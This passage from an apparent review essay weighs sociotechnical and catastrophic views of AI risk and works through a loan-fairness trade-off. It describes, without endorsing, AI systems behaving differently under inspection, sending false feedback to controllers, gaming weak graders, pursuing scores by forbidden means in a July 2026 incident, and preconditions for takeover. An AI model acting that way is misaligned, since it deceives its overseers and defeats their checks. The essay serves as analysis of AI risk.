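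Part of their case is about the people who hold the opposite view. They describe worries about catastrophe as organised and influential, and connect them with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology. They may be right about these movements, but that does not show the worries are mistaken.

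The stronger evidence for sociotechnical explanation is the history of disasters. It supports the view that incentives, haste and ignored warnings can defeat sound engineering, and there is no obvious reason why AI companies should be exempt. However, no reactor or space shuttle had a component that could recognise an inspection and behave differently during it. The historical record includes people in those organisations hiding bad news, but not machines doing so. Leveson's diagrams could include a controller that sends false feedback, so the method might extend to AI systems that conceal their behaviour, even though the historical evidence does not.

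Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, takes nearly the opposite view. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

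There is good evidence for the second half of that concern, including the models that learned to cheat a weak grader and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. These cases show that agents will pursue a score by forbidden means, sometimes on a large scale. They don't show that agents seek control over people, or indicate when a takeover might happen. For a takeover, models would also need the ability to carry one out and an aim that persisted from one setting to another. The people in charge would also have to fail to stop them, and whether they would fail is a sociotechnical question.

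Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between these two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that when its effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. This is plausible for effects that depend on adoption. A hospital has to buy software, retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before patients notice any difference. It is less convincing for agents that act without permission, because the effects of the agents in the July incident did not depend on anyone adopting them.

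Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Taking control of a society would be about as open-ended as a task can be, so if the gap persists, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that a takeover is near. But they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could happen inside a few companies and would face fewer of the delays that hospitals face in adopting AI.

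The three positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. In Christiano's account, somebody chooses a flawed way to grade a model, and the model then learns something from it that nobody intended. Safety engineers are well placed to study the choice of grading, but what the model learned is a fact about its weights, and a rule against asking about risk "from AI" would rule out studying it. Kroll and colleagues have good reason to distrust forecasts that consider only the model, but not to reject questions about risk from AI altogether.

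### A defence called pragmatism

Watson and colleagues defend the approach, which they call sociotechnical pragmatism, as a middle position between two extremes. Sociotechnical dogmatism is the view that technology drives progress and that slowing it down does harm. Sociotechnical scepticism is the view that technology tends to worsen injustice and cannot solve social problems. Its strong form also includes the claim that there are no objective facts or values by which to judge the matter. Watson and colleagues admit that few people accept either extreme in full, so a middle position can rather easily look sensible by comparison.

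Pragmatism is an American school of philosophy that judges ideas by the difference they make in practice. Watson and colleagues draw on it to assume that people and technology shape each other, that no single theory captures a social problem, and that judging whether an AI system is good requires asking what it is for and what would replace it. The usual alternative to an algorithm is a bureaucracy with its own rules, rather than a wise and patient official. They cite research on housing vouchers and school funding in which those rules sorted people into broad categories and so treated different degrees of need as the same.

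Their main example is fairness, which has at least 21 competing mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible. A small case shows why. Suppose a bank can predict perfectly who will repay a loan. In one group of 100 applicants 50 would repay, and in another group of 100 only 20 would. If the bank lends to exactly those 70 people, it treats everyone who would repay alike, whichever group they belong to. That satisfies one definition of fairness. But it violates demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups. If the bank approves n people in each group, where n is between 20 and 50, it will make at least

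(50 − n) + (n − 20) = 30

mistakes in 200 decisions. The first term counts people in the first group who would have repaid but got no loan, and the second counts people in the other group who got a loan and will default. Parity therefore reduces accuracy from 100% to 85%, and no better model can avoid this.

Watson and colleagues recommend plotting such trade-offs openly and letting the people affected debate them, which is more useful than declaring that an algorithm is fair or that no algorithm could be. The options worth debating lie on the Pareto frontier, where improving one value means giving up some of another. But the plot can hide a choice about which mistakes to make. If n is 20, all 30 mistakes are refusals of reliable borrowers in the first group. If n is 50, they are all loans that people in the second group cannot repay. Accuracy and parity are the same in both cases, so a chart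 with those two axes would show them as a single point. Somebody has to decide which values to plot, and Winner would ask who that is.

SHAP, a popular explanation tool, treats a model as a black box and scores each input by how far it raised or lowered a particular output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. Watson and colleagues answer that explanations, like maps, can leave things out and still be useful, and that a doctor and a patient may reasonably want different explanations of the same diagnosis.

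An explanation can be useful to someone without being true. Blaming the operator for the Tempe crash, for example, was convenient for everyone else involved. Watson and colleagues write that, for a pragmatist, what is true matters less than what is useful. That would be a worrying principle for an accident investigator to follow. They partly address this problem by adding that an explanation's reliability depends on how far others can test or reproduce it.

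They also demand precise descriptions of problems, but one of their own examples doesn't meet that standard. They attribute the Dutch government's resignation in 2021 to SyRI, an algorithm that they say wrongly accused over 26,000 families of benefit fraud. The government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. SyRI was a separate system, which a court in The Hague had stopped in 2020. They therefore blame an algorithm for harm that owed at least as much to a repayment rule.

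Watson and colleagues argue for pragmatism through examples and do not compare the results of pragmatic policies with those of other policies. They also acknowledge that pragmatism leaves most ethical conflicts unresolved, and that worries about very powerful AI do not fit neatly between their two extremes. This last gap may be the most serious. Pragmatists try something, measure what happens and revise it. Uber could do that with its braking rule, and the Danish Business Authority with its signature checker, because both were still able to make repairs after the fault. Some failures of advanced AI might not allow a second attempt. A pragmatist could propose testing each new model in a small, closed setting first, but that works only if the model behaves there as it would outside.
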